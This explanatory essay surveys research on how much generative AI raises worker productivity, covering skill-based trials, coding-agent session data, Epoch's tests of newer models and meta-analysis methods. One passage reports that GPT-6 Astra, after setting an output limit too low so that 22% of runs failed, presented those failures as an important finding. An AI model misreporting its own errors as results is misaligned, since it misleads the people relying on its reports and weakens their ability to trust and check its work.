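How much a worker gains from AI depends on how good the model is at the task, what the worker would have done without it, and whether the worker acts on its answer. GPT-4 did well on the shoe exercise and failed the brand exercise, and consultants who used it did better on the first and worse on the second. But GPT-4 did very well on the diagnosis cases alone, and doctors who could use it hardly improved. It also greatly raised consultants' scores on a programming task that it could not complete alone.

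AI may also help more when mistakes are easy to spot. The assistant for debt cases showed law students the quotation behind each answer, and they became faster and more accurate. In the brand exercise, graders found notes written with GPT-4 more persuasive even when the notes recommended the wrong brand. The trial with short office texts doesn't fit this explanation. Most of the ChatGPT users edited its text little or not at all, so they can't have done much checking, yet they still saved a lot of time. But a mistake in that trial would have harmed nobody. Easy checking matters most when errors have consequences, which is one reason a set exercise can make AI look more useful than it would be at work.

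A third possibility is that jobs gain when they rely on knowledge that is written down and isn't particular to one workplace. Teachers used such knowledge to plan school science lessons, and they planned them faster with ChatGPT. The developers on familiar projects had to follow the maintainers' unwritten rules, and AI slowed them down. But the support agents at the software company also relied on local knowledge, some of it never written down as rules, and they gained 15% with an assistant that had learned from the company's old conversations. Local knowledge therefore seems to be an obstacle mainly when the tool has no record to learn it from. Even a record isn't always enough, because the files for the brand exercise contained everything the consultants needed and AI still didn't help them.

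Workers might also gain because they are weak at the task without help. This explanation fits the consultants who could not program and the weakest fifth of support agents, but not the business owners in Kenya, among whom the weaker half did worse with help.

Finally, a job may gain less if the later stages of the work can't handle the extra output. This is a good explanation for the results at the 718 firms, where developers submitted more code but teams did not detectably finish more planned work. It doesn't explain the slowdown on familiar projects, where developers lost time before anyone else reviewed their code.

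The last explanation is about what happens after a worker has made a gain, so it is compatible with any of the others. The quality of the model, the effort of checking its output and the worker's skill affect whether there is a gain at all, and a simple calculation shows how they interact.

Suppose a beginner needs 60 minutes to do a task alone. With AI, the beginner spends 5 minutes describing the task and 10 checking the draft, and must still do the task by hand if the draft is unusable. If a share p of drafts is unusable, the average time with AI is 15 + 60p minutes, so AI saves time as long as p is below 75%. An expert who needs 20 minutes alone would average 15 + 20p minutes with AI, and would save time only if p were below 25%. If half the drafts were unusable, AI would cut the beginner's time by 15 minutes per task on average and add 5 minutes to the expert's.

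But experts may check faster. If this expert needs only 3 minutes to check a draft, AI saves time as long as fewer than 60% of drafts are unusable. An expert may also describe the task better and get fewer bad drafts. Expertise therefore leaves less time to save but makes the tool easier to use well, and either effect could be larger. The calculation also assumes that the worker recognizes every unusable draft. Beginners are less likely to recognize them, and many trained consultants in the brand exercise failed to.

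### Do weaker workers gain more?

Most trials that compare workers by skill study people in the same occupation, whom employers have already selected for similar abilities, so the comparison covers a narrow range. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range by studying 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had a high school diploma and at most half of a further degree, while the more educated group had completed more than half.

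In late 2025, each participant answered an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store. They had to find the cause in a short report with text, a table and a graph, and then propose a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that already had the report. Another model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers for content and writing. Two economics students also graded a tenth of the answers by hand, with similar results.

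Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. Access to the assistant raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834. This reduced the gap to 0.139 standard deviations, so AI closed about three quarters of it.

Cruces and colleagues split people by education, not by a first score, so the weaker group's larger gain can't be explained by people recovering from a bad start. The two groups also used the assistant about equally often (81% and 86%). The researchers caution that use may be less equal in real workplaces, which could leave more of the gap between the groups in place or widen it.

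The task suited AI, however, because it required no knowledge of a particular firm, and participants did not have to find the relevant documents or decide what to give the model. The trial shows that AI can make up for much of a difference in reading, reasoning and writing on a self-contained problem, but not that someone without a degree could do a graduate's job.

After the task, all participants had to state the cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than less educated participants who had not, but still 0.200 below more educated participants who had used it. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even if they made little effort, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard. Some participants may have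 remembered what the assistant had told them a few minutes earlier without learning how to find the cause of a new problem.

### Work beyond an apprentice's training

AI can also help people do tasks they have no training for. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (2026), Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested this with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. They gave a randomly chosen group ChatGPT Pro accounts, while the others worked without internet access. After a first task without AI, each apprentice did one task from the apprenticeship curriculum and two that required the skills of a junior software or network engineer.

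AI raised the share of available points that apprentices earned by 44 percentage points on the curriculum task and by 26 to 31 percentage points on the tasks beyond the curriculum. Overall, scores roughly doubled. Apprentices with AI were more likely to hand in an answer, especially on the tasks that the control group found hardest, and those who handed one in also scored higher.

The control group had no internet access because apprentices take their exams without it. At work, apprentices could look up documentation or ask a colleague, so the gain would probably be smaller. It would not necessarily disappear, since the consultants' programming scores rose a great deal even though their control group could search the web.

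Apprentices with less schooling did not gain systematically more or less than the others, but apprentices who rated themselves as better at using AI generally gained more. At least two kinds of skill therefore matter here. People who are bad at the task have more room to improve, and skill with AI helps them do so.

After each task, the apprentices also answered four questions without AI, and those who had used ChatGPT understood the material at least as well as the control group. By contrast, programmers learning the Trio library understood less after using an AI assistant. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues (2026), described by Brosch and colleagues, AI improved junior lawyers' work most, but when the lawyers later worked without it, only the senior ones did better. The workers AI helps most during a task may therefore not be the ones who learn most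 from using it.

### Expertise in coding sessions

Some studies find larger gains for stronger workers. Cruces and colleagues cite two of them. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) studied data on more than 160,000 software developers and found that the productivity gains went mostly to experienced developers. Roldan (2024) found that AI helped the better participants in a university debating competition more than the weaker ones.

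Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) appears to support this. It covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each session and rated the person's expertise at that task, from novice to expert, based on how precise their instructions were, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to follow.

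The main measure was verified success, which required both a judgment that the person had achieved their aim and hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the person's explicit confirmation. Novices reached it in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, verified success ranged from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices also gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

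Most of the difference was between novices and people with a working knowledge of the subject, and further expertise added little. A programming background mattered less. People in software occupations reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

Anthropic compared sessions that matched on type of work, estimated value, subject, month and broad occupational group. Even so, part of the relationship between expertise and success may come from how it measured expertise. If Claude's first response fits the request, the person has little to correct and may look more expert. Experts may also be more likely to run tests or save their code, so more of their successes would count as verified. The gap was smaller on the looser measure of at least partial success, which 77% of novices' sessions reached, compared with 91–92% of sessions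 by people rated intermediate or higher.

### Tool, task or design?

Much of the apparent conflict between Anthropic's result and the trials arises because Anthropic had no group working without AI. It measured how well people did with the tool, not how much the tool helped them. Suppose novices would have succeeded in 2% of these sessions without Claude and experts in 25%. Their success rates with Claude, 15% and 33%, would then mean gains of 13 percentage points for novices and 8 for experts. The experts would still have done better, just as the more educated participants in Argentina gained less from AI but kept a small lead when using it.

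The study's design can't explain the result in Kenya, because the researchers compared weaker owners with similar owners who had no assistant. The type of task is a more likely explanation. In Argentina, each problem had a cause that participants could find in the report, and a good answer from the assistant worked for everyone. The owners in Kenya had to judge which suggestions suited their own shop. Weaker workers seem to gain most when they can use a good answer as it is, and less when they have to choose between answers. No trial has tested this directly by giving the same people both kinds of task.

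Who gains may also depend on the tool. A coding agent can take many steps after each instruction, so a vague request may lead to a lot of misdirected work. In Anthropic's data, a typical novice's instruction led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12. This suggests that experts can delegate more, but testing whether agents favour experts would require a trial that compares agents with assistants for both groups. Better AI could also change who benefits. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which improvements in AI can reverse its effect on inequality.

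### How far current models have moved the limits

Most of the trials in the table tested models that are several generations old. In October 2026, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried six newer models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

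In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. These models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

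Epoch published another round of tests in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

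A general ranking of models doesn't show which one will help with a particular job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares GPT-6 Astra, which set a record in mathematics, with Fable 5.1, which scored higher in software engineering.

Epoch tested the models alone, so its scores don't measure how much time the models would save an employee. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements might need ten minutes of corrections, or it might depend on a mistake that makes the rest useless. Epoch also took all the tasks from its own work, which is mostly research and communication about AI.

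AI can now do some work that it previously could not. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a real freelance project as well as a paid professional, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

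Results that depended on the model making simple errors are the most likely to be out of date. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that AI's abilities are still uneven but its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. GPT-4's wrong answer in the brand exercise and the poor images in the 2024 advertising experiment are therefore weak evidence about current models. Many trials also gave people only a chat window, while agents can now open files, run programs and test their own work.

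Language models still have difficulty with work that depends on information scattered across an organization. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test based on projects lasting several weeks, in which the models had to use thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 had the best score but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, and on 31 of the 91 tasks no model met even half the requirements. All the information was in writing, so the difficulty was in finding and combining the relevant parts. An experienced employee often already knows much of that information.

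The mistakes that remain can also be harder for a beginner to notice. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who had run such experiments would probably suspect the limit first, but a newcomer might put the finding in the report.

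## Why an average effect misleads about a particular job

Results that differ this much are awkward to use, so people often average them in a meta-analysis. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, collected 45 studies of people using generative AI for real work. They could express the results of 41 of these as percentage changes in productivity, which gave them 1,161 estimates. The average depends heavily on how much each estimate counts:

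| Method | How much each estimate counts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | All count equally | 26.2% |
| One true effect | Precise estimates count far more | 1.5% |
| Many true effects | Precise estimates count only a little more | 18.9% |
| Many true effects, grouped by study | As above, but allowing for similar results within a study | 16.7% |

Coupé and Wu's preferred estimate of the productivity gain is 16.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 22%. They point out that this is the gain on a task, not on a whole job.

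### Four averages from the same estimates

In the plain mean, a study with 50 estimates counts 50 times as much as a study with one. A few very large estimates also pull the mean above the median, which is 14.7%.

The 1.5% figure comes from assuming that every study measured the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. Each estimate is therefore weighted by one divided by its squared standard error, as in the combined result for developers at three companies. An estimate with a standard error of 1 percentage point counts 100 times as much as one with a standard error of 10. An earlier version of *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* explains that a handful of studies can dominate the result. The assumption of a single true effect is also hard to defend when some studies measured coding speed and others the creativity of short stories.

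The third method assumes that each estimate has its own true effect, scattered around a common mean. It adds the variance of the true effects to each squared standard error before calculating the weights. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 30 points, the more precise of the two estimates above would count only 11% more than the other (1,000/901), so the result would be much closer to the plain mean.

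The fourth method also accounts for the fact that estimates from one study tend to be similar, because they come from the same people using the same tool. Coupé and Wu had to assume how strongly the sampling errors within a study are related. Assuming no relation raises the average from 16.7% to 20.4%.

None of these methods weights estimates by how many people do that kind of work, so even the preferred figure describes the studies researchers have run, not a typical hour at work. People who read only the abstracts would get a still higher figure, because the 20 that give a percentage average about 33%.

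### Correcting for unpublished results

Averages can also be too high if researchers don't publish studies that find no effect. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if only significant results are published, the least precise studies will show the largest gains. Coupé and Wu found this pattern, with the estimated gain rising by about 1.5 percentage points for each extra point of standard error. Extrapolating to a standard error of zero, which would be a perfectly precise study, gives an average gain of 7.4%.

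A second correction uses the squared standard error, which adjusts precise studies less, and leaves the average at 16.7%. Coupé and Wu prefer this correction, as is usual once the first has found an effect above zero. However, the first fits their data better by the measure they used to choose between weighting methods, so its lower figure is hard to dismiss.

Unpublished studies could explain the pattern, but so could the fact that small studies are often laboratory exercises, where gains tend to be larger. The correction may therefore remove some real effects. The corrected estimate is also less stable than the preferred average. In the earlier version, with 32 studies instead of 41, the first correction gave 10.5%, while the preferred average was 16.7% in both versions.

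### Why a new setting is harder to predict than the mean

Coupé and Wu also calculated I², the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences rather than sampling error. It was 99.9%, so the estimates would be almost as far apart even if all the studies had far more participants.

A high I² does not by itself show that the effects differ much. With extremely precise studies, I² could be close to 100% even if all the true effects were between 16% and 18%. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 tutorial, warns that an I² of 90% is compatible with effects that are all large and beneficial or that range from beneficial to harmful. In Coupé and Wu's data, about one estimate in six was zero or negative, though some could be due to chance. Twelve of the 45 studies reported mixed effects in their abstracts, with gains for some tasks or people and losses for others.

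The confidence interval of 11% to 22% measures only how precisely researchers know the mean, not this spread. Suppose half of all jobs gain 40% from AI and half lose 10%, so that the mean gain is 15%. A study that precisely measured the gain in 1,000 randomly chosen jobs would estimate the mean to within about 1.6 points, and a study of 10,000 jobs would estimate it to within half a point. The jobs would vary just as much in the larger study, and none would gain 15%.

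Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, recommend reporting a prediction interval, which is the range likely to contain the true effect in 95% of comparable settings. They calculate it as

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true effects, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t is a multiplier slightly above 2 unless there are very few studies. More studies reduce SE but not τ², because τ² measures real differences between the effects.

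*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* pools 16 effects from 14 studies of programmers and reports an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The prediction interval, calculated from the reported τ² of 0.22, a standard error of 0.13 and a t value of 2.13, runs from −0.71 to 1.37. It is about four times as wide as the confidence interval and includes large losses.

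Siemens and colleagues also suggest estimating the share of comparable settings in which a treatment does harm. By their method, AI would make programmers less productive in about a quarter of settings like these. That estimate is rough because it depends on true effects following a bell curve, and because 16 results are too few to measure their spread well.

Even an average for a single profession can mislead a particular team. These studies all cover programming, but the average effect is 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two could be zero. A company should therefore give more weight to 0.19 than to the overall average of 0.33, although the company average comes from only three studies. Study quality may also matter, since studies with a lower risk of bias average 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the others, but this difference could be due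 to chance.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gives a more precise average from a much larger collection of studies. It used AI agents to find papers and extract results, which produced 1,955 effects from 420 papers on many kinds of task. People with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.61. But even the sign of the average depends on the comparison. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI.

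Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the differences between experiments limit how well their averages apply to any particular use. They also note that putting speed, accuracy and creativity on one scale does not make gains in them equally valuable. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### From tasks to a job

Even if researchers knew the exact effect on every task, averaging those effects would not give the effect on a job. People divide their time between tasks differently, so the calculation has to take that into account:

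time saved = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × proportional saving on the task)

Suppose AI cuts the time for writing drafts by 40% and for searching documents by 20%. It makes no difference to meetings, and specialized work takes 10% longer because the worker has to correct the AI's mistakes. Two people with the same job title both work 40 hours a week, but they spend the time differently:

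| Task | Saving | First worker's hours | Hours saved | Second worker's hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing drafts | 40% | 8 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Searching documents | 20% | 6 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Meetings | 0% | 14 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Specialized work | −10% | 12 | −1.2 | 12 | −1.2 |
| Whole week | | 40 | 3.2 (8%) | 40 | 0 (0%) |

The unweighted mean of the four effects is 12.5%, which is too high for both workers. It would be correct for someone who spent ten hours a week on each task. If researchers had tested only drafting and searching, the mean would be 30%.

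Both workers would do better if they stopped using AI for specialized work. The first would then save 4.4 hours (11%) and the second 1.2 hours (3%). But they would have to notice that AI was slowing them down, and the developers in METR's first trial did not.

The saving in the formula also has to be an average over all the work of that type in the job. A trial may find a 40% saving on a press release that fits into a short prompt, but some drafts in a real office depend on a long negotiation with a client. The formula also treats the tasks as independent. If faster drafts lead to longer meetings about them, some of the saving disappears.

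### Incomplete take-up

The calculation assumes that both workers use AI whenever they do one of these tasks. If the first worker used it for only half of the work in each category, the saving would fall from 8% to 4%. If only 60% of a team with the same working week used AI this much, the team would save an average of 2.4%. Danish chatbot users reported saving 2.8% of their working hours. The ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), which reviews experiments as well as surveys from seven countries, also finds that workers report saving a few per cent of their hours.

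A pooled average may combine studies in which very different shares of participants used AI. Many of the programming studies compared people who had been offered AI with people who had not, without checking who used it, so an average of their results partly reflects how many participants used the tool. An employer who expects more or less use than in the trials would have to adjust for that, but a pooled figure seldom gives enough information to do so.

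### Which jobs and firms get studied

Researchers tend to study work they can easily measure and divide into short exercises. Coding was the most common task in Coupé and Wu's sample, with 13 studies, although programmers are a small share of the workforce.

The firms in trials are not a random sample either. A company that agrees to a trial usually has good records, enough staff to form two groups and some reason to think that the tool will help. Managers may then choose the tool's most promising use, as they did at the online retailer. Suppose AI raises output by 20% in the tenth of firms that have a large digital archive and by 2% in the rest. The average gain across all firms is 3.8% (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2), but if only firms with an archive agree to take part, ten trials might all find a gain of about 20%. Running more trials in the same kind of firm would make that estimate look more certain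 without bringing it closer to the average.

Selection can also make the measured gain too small, as when developers who refuse to work without AI stay out of a trial. Researchers therefore can't correct for selection by lowering every estimate, and need to know who stayed out of each trial and why.

### Averages over old models

Pooled estimates also combine tools from different years. Half of the 16 effects in the programming meta-analysis come from tools built on GPT-3 or models derived from it, and only two come from studies that list GPT-4o or a version of Claude Sonnet. Most experiments in the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used GPT-based models, and few tested others, such as Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. An average across these tools doesn't describe any one tool that an employer could buy today.

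In the programming meta-analysis, the average gain stayed about the same as studies from 2022 to 2025 accumulated. The researchers suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains, but this is weak evidence for that. Each new average included all the earlier studies, so recent results could change it only slowly. The researchers also ordered the studies by publication year, and a paper may appear years after its experiment. If later studies took place more often in real projects, where gains are smaller, that could also hide an improvement in the tools.

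### A forecast from two studies

Forecasts for a whole economy need an average. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, argues that the gain in national productivity is the share of tasks AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. This holds as long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper.

Coupé and Wu point out that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, took the average saving from only two studies in a 2024 version of his paper. The best-known results at the time were a 40% reduction in time from Noy and Zhang's writing trial and a 14% increase in output per hour from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of support agents. The mean of the two figures is 27%. Mixing the two measures matters little here, because 14% more output per hour is equivalent to a 12% saving in time, which gives a mean of 26%.

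Acemoglu multiplied the 27% by 0.57 to get a saving in overall costs of 15.4%. He also needed the share of tasks affected. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he used one study suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of US job tasks. Another found that firms could profitably automate 23% of the suitable computer vision tasks, which involve interpreting images, within ten years. Multiplying these figures gives

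0.20 × 0.23 × 0.154 ≈ 0.7%

His estimate is slightly lower, at less than 0.66% over ten years, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026). The estimate is for total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it.

The forecast is proportional to the average saving, so replacing 27% with Coupé and Wu's preferred 16.7% would lower the forecast from 0.7% to about 0.4%, and using 7.4% would lower it to 0.2%. The share of tasks matters even more, since the gain would be about 3% if firms used AI for all the exposed tasks instead of 23% of them.

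The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework but assumes that AI affects a larger share of output. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, that share is about 10% of US output in the short run and 15% after two decades. The paper's average saving in labour costs starts at about 25%, close to Acemoglu's figure, but can rise to 40% as the tools improve.

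Critics object more to what the calculation leaves out than to the 27%. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it, such as by speeding up research. The essay suggests that even a fairly mild change in how research is done could double the rate of productivity growth. A better average of trial results would not answer this objection, because the trials measure performance on existing tasks and not the value of new discoveries.

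Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) tried two approaches, according to an article on interest.co.nz. The first follows Acemoglu's. The second compares AI with earlier technological revolutions, so it doesn't require an average from trials, but it assumes that AI resembles those technologies.

The two studies behind the 27% figure also tested early models, so they can't show how much a model released several years later will save or how many more tasks it will be able to do.

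The International Center for Law & Economics defends the low forecast as deliberately conservative and notes that gains stay limited if AI does well on only some tasks and its work is costly to check. Acemoglu told MIT, "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years."

More recent national productivity figures may point to a larger effect. Imas reports that the economist Jason Furman now agrees with Erik Brynjolfsson that the figures reflect a boost from AI, although Imas does not consider the matter settled. National productivity also changes for many other reasons, so a rise would be weak evidence about the size of AI's contribution.

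### A study that MIT disowned

Unreliable data can also distort an average. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool for discovering materials at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper claimed that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

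After an internal review, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or research. Acemoglu and his MIT colleague David Autor, who were thanked in a footnote, had raised concerns about the paper. In a statement in MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), they wrote that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussions. They made their view public because the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science, although no journal had published it. According to The Atlantic, the website hosting the paper later removed it.

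The paper is not on Coupé and Wu's list of studies, so it did not affect their averages. But a meta-analysis that included it could have given it a lot of weight, because methods that favour precise estimates calculate precision from the reported numbers, whether or not the underlying data are sound. Leaving out one study at a time helps show how much any single result matters. In the programming meta-analysis, the average was 0.33 with every study included and between 0.24 and 0.38 with one left out, so no single study was responsible for the gain.

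### When an average is useful

An average is the right figure for estimating the total effect on a large group, provided that each task is weighted by the time the group spends on it. Suppose a ministry has 1,000 staff, of whom 100 work like the first person in the example above and 900 like the second. The first group saves 8% of its time and the second saves none, so the ministry saves 0.8%. Weighting the two groups equally would give 4%, and weighting the four tasks equally would give 12.5%. Only the 0.8% figure is useful for the ministry's budget, although no member of staff saves that share of their time.

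Some errors also matter less across a large group, because overestimates of the saving on some tasks can partly offset underestimates on others. This doesn't help if most trials share the same fault, such as using exercises that suit AI unusually well.

Even a correctly weighted average can mislead someone deciding who should get a tool. It was misleading for the business owners in Kenya, because AI had opposite effects on the weaker and stronger halves of the group.

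An average can also help estimate the effect on a single job when the only local evidence is a small trial. Suppose a firm measures a saving of 50% in its own trial, with a standard error of 20 points, while comparable workplaces save 17% on average. If the true savings in those workplaces have a standard deviation of 20 points, the trial and the average should get equal weight, and the best estimate is about 34%. If the standard deviation is 40 points, the average should get only a fifth of the weight, and the best estimate is about 43%.
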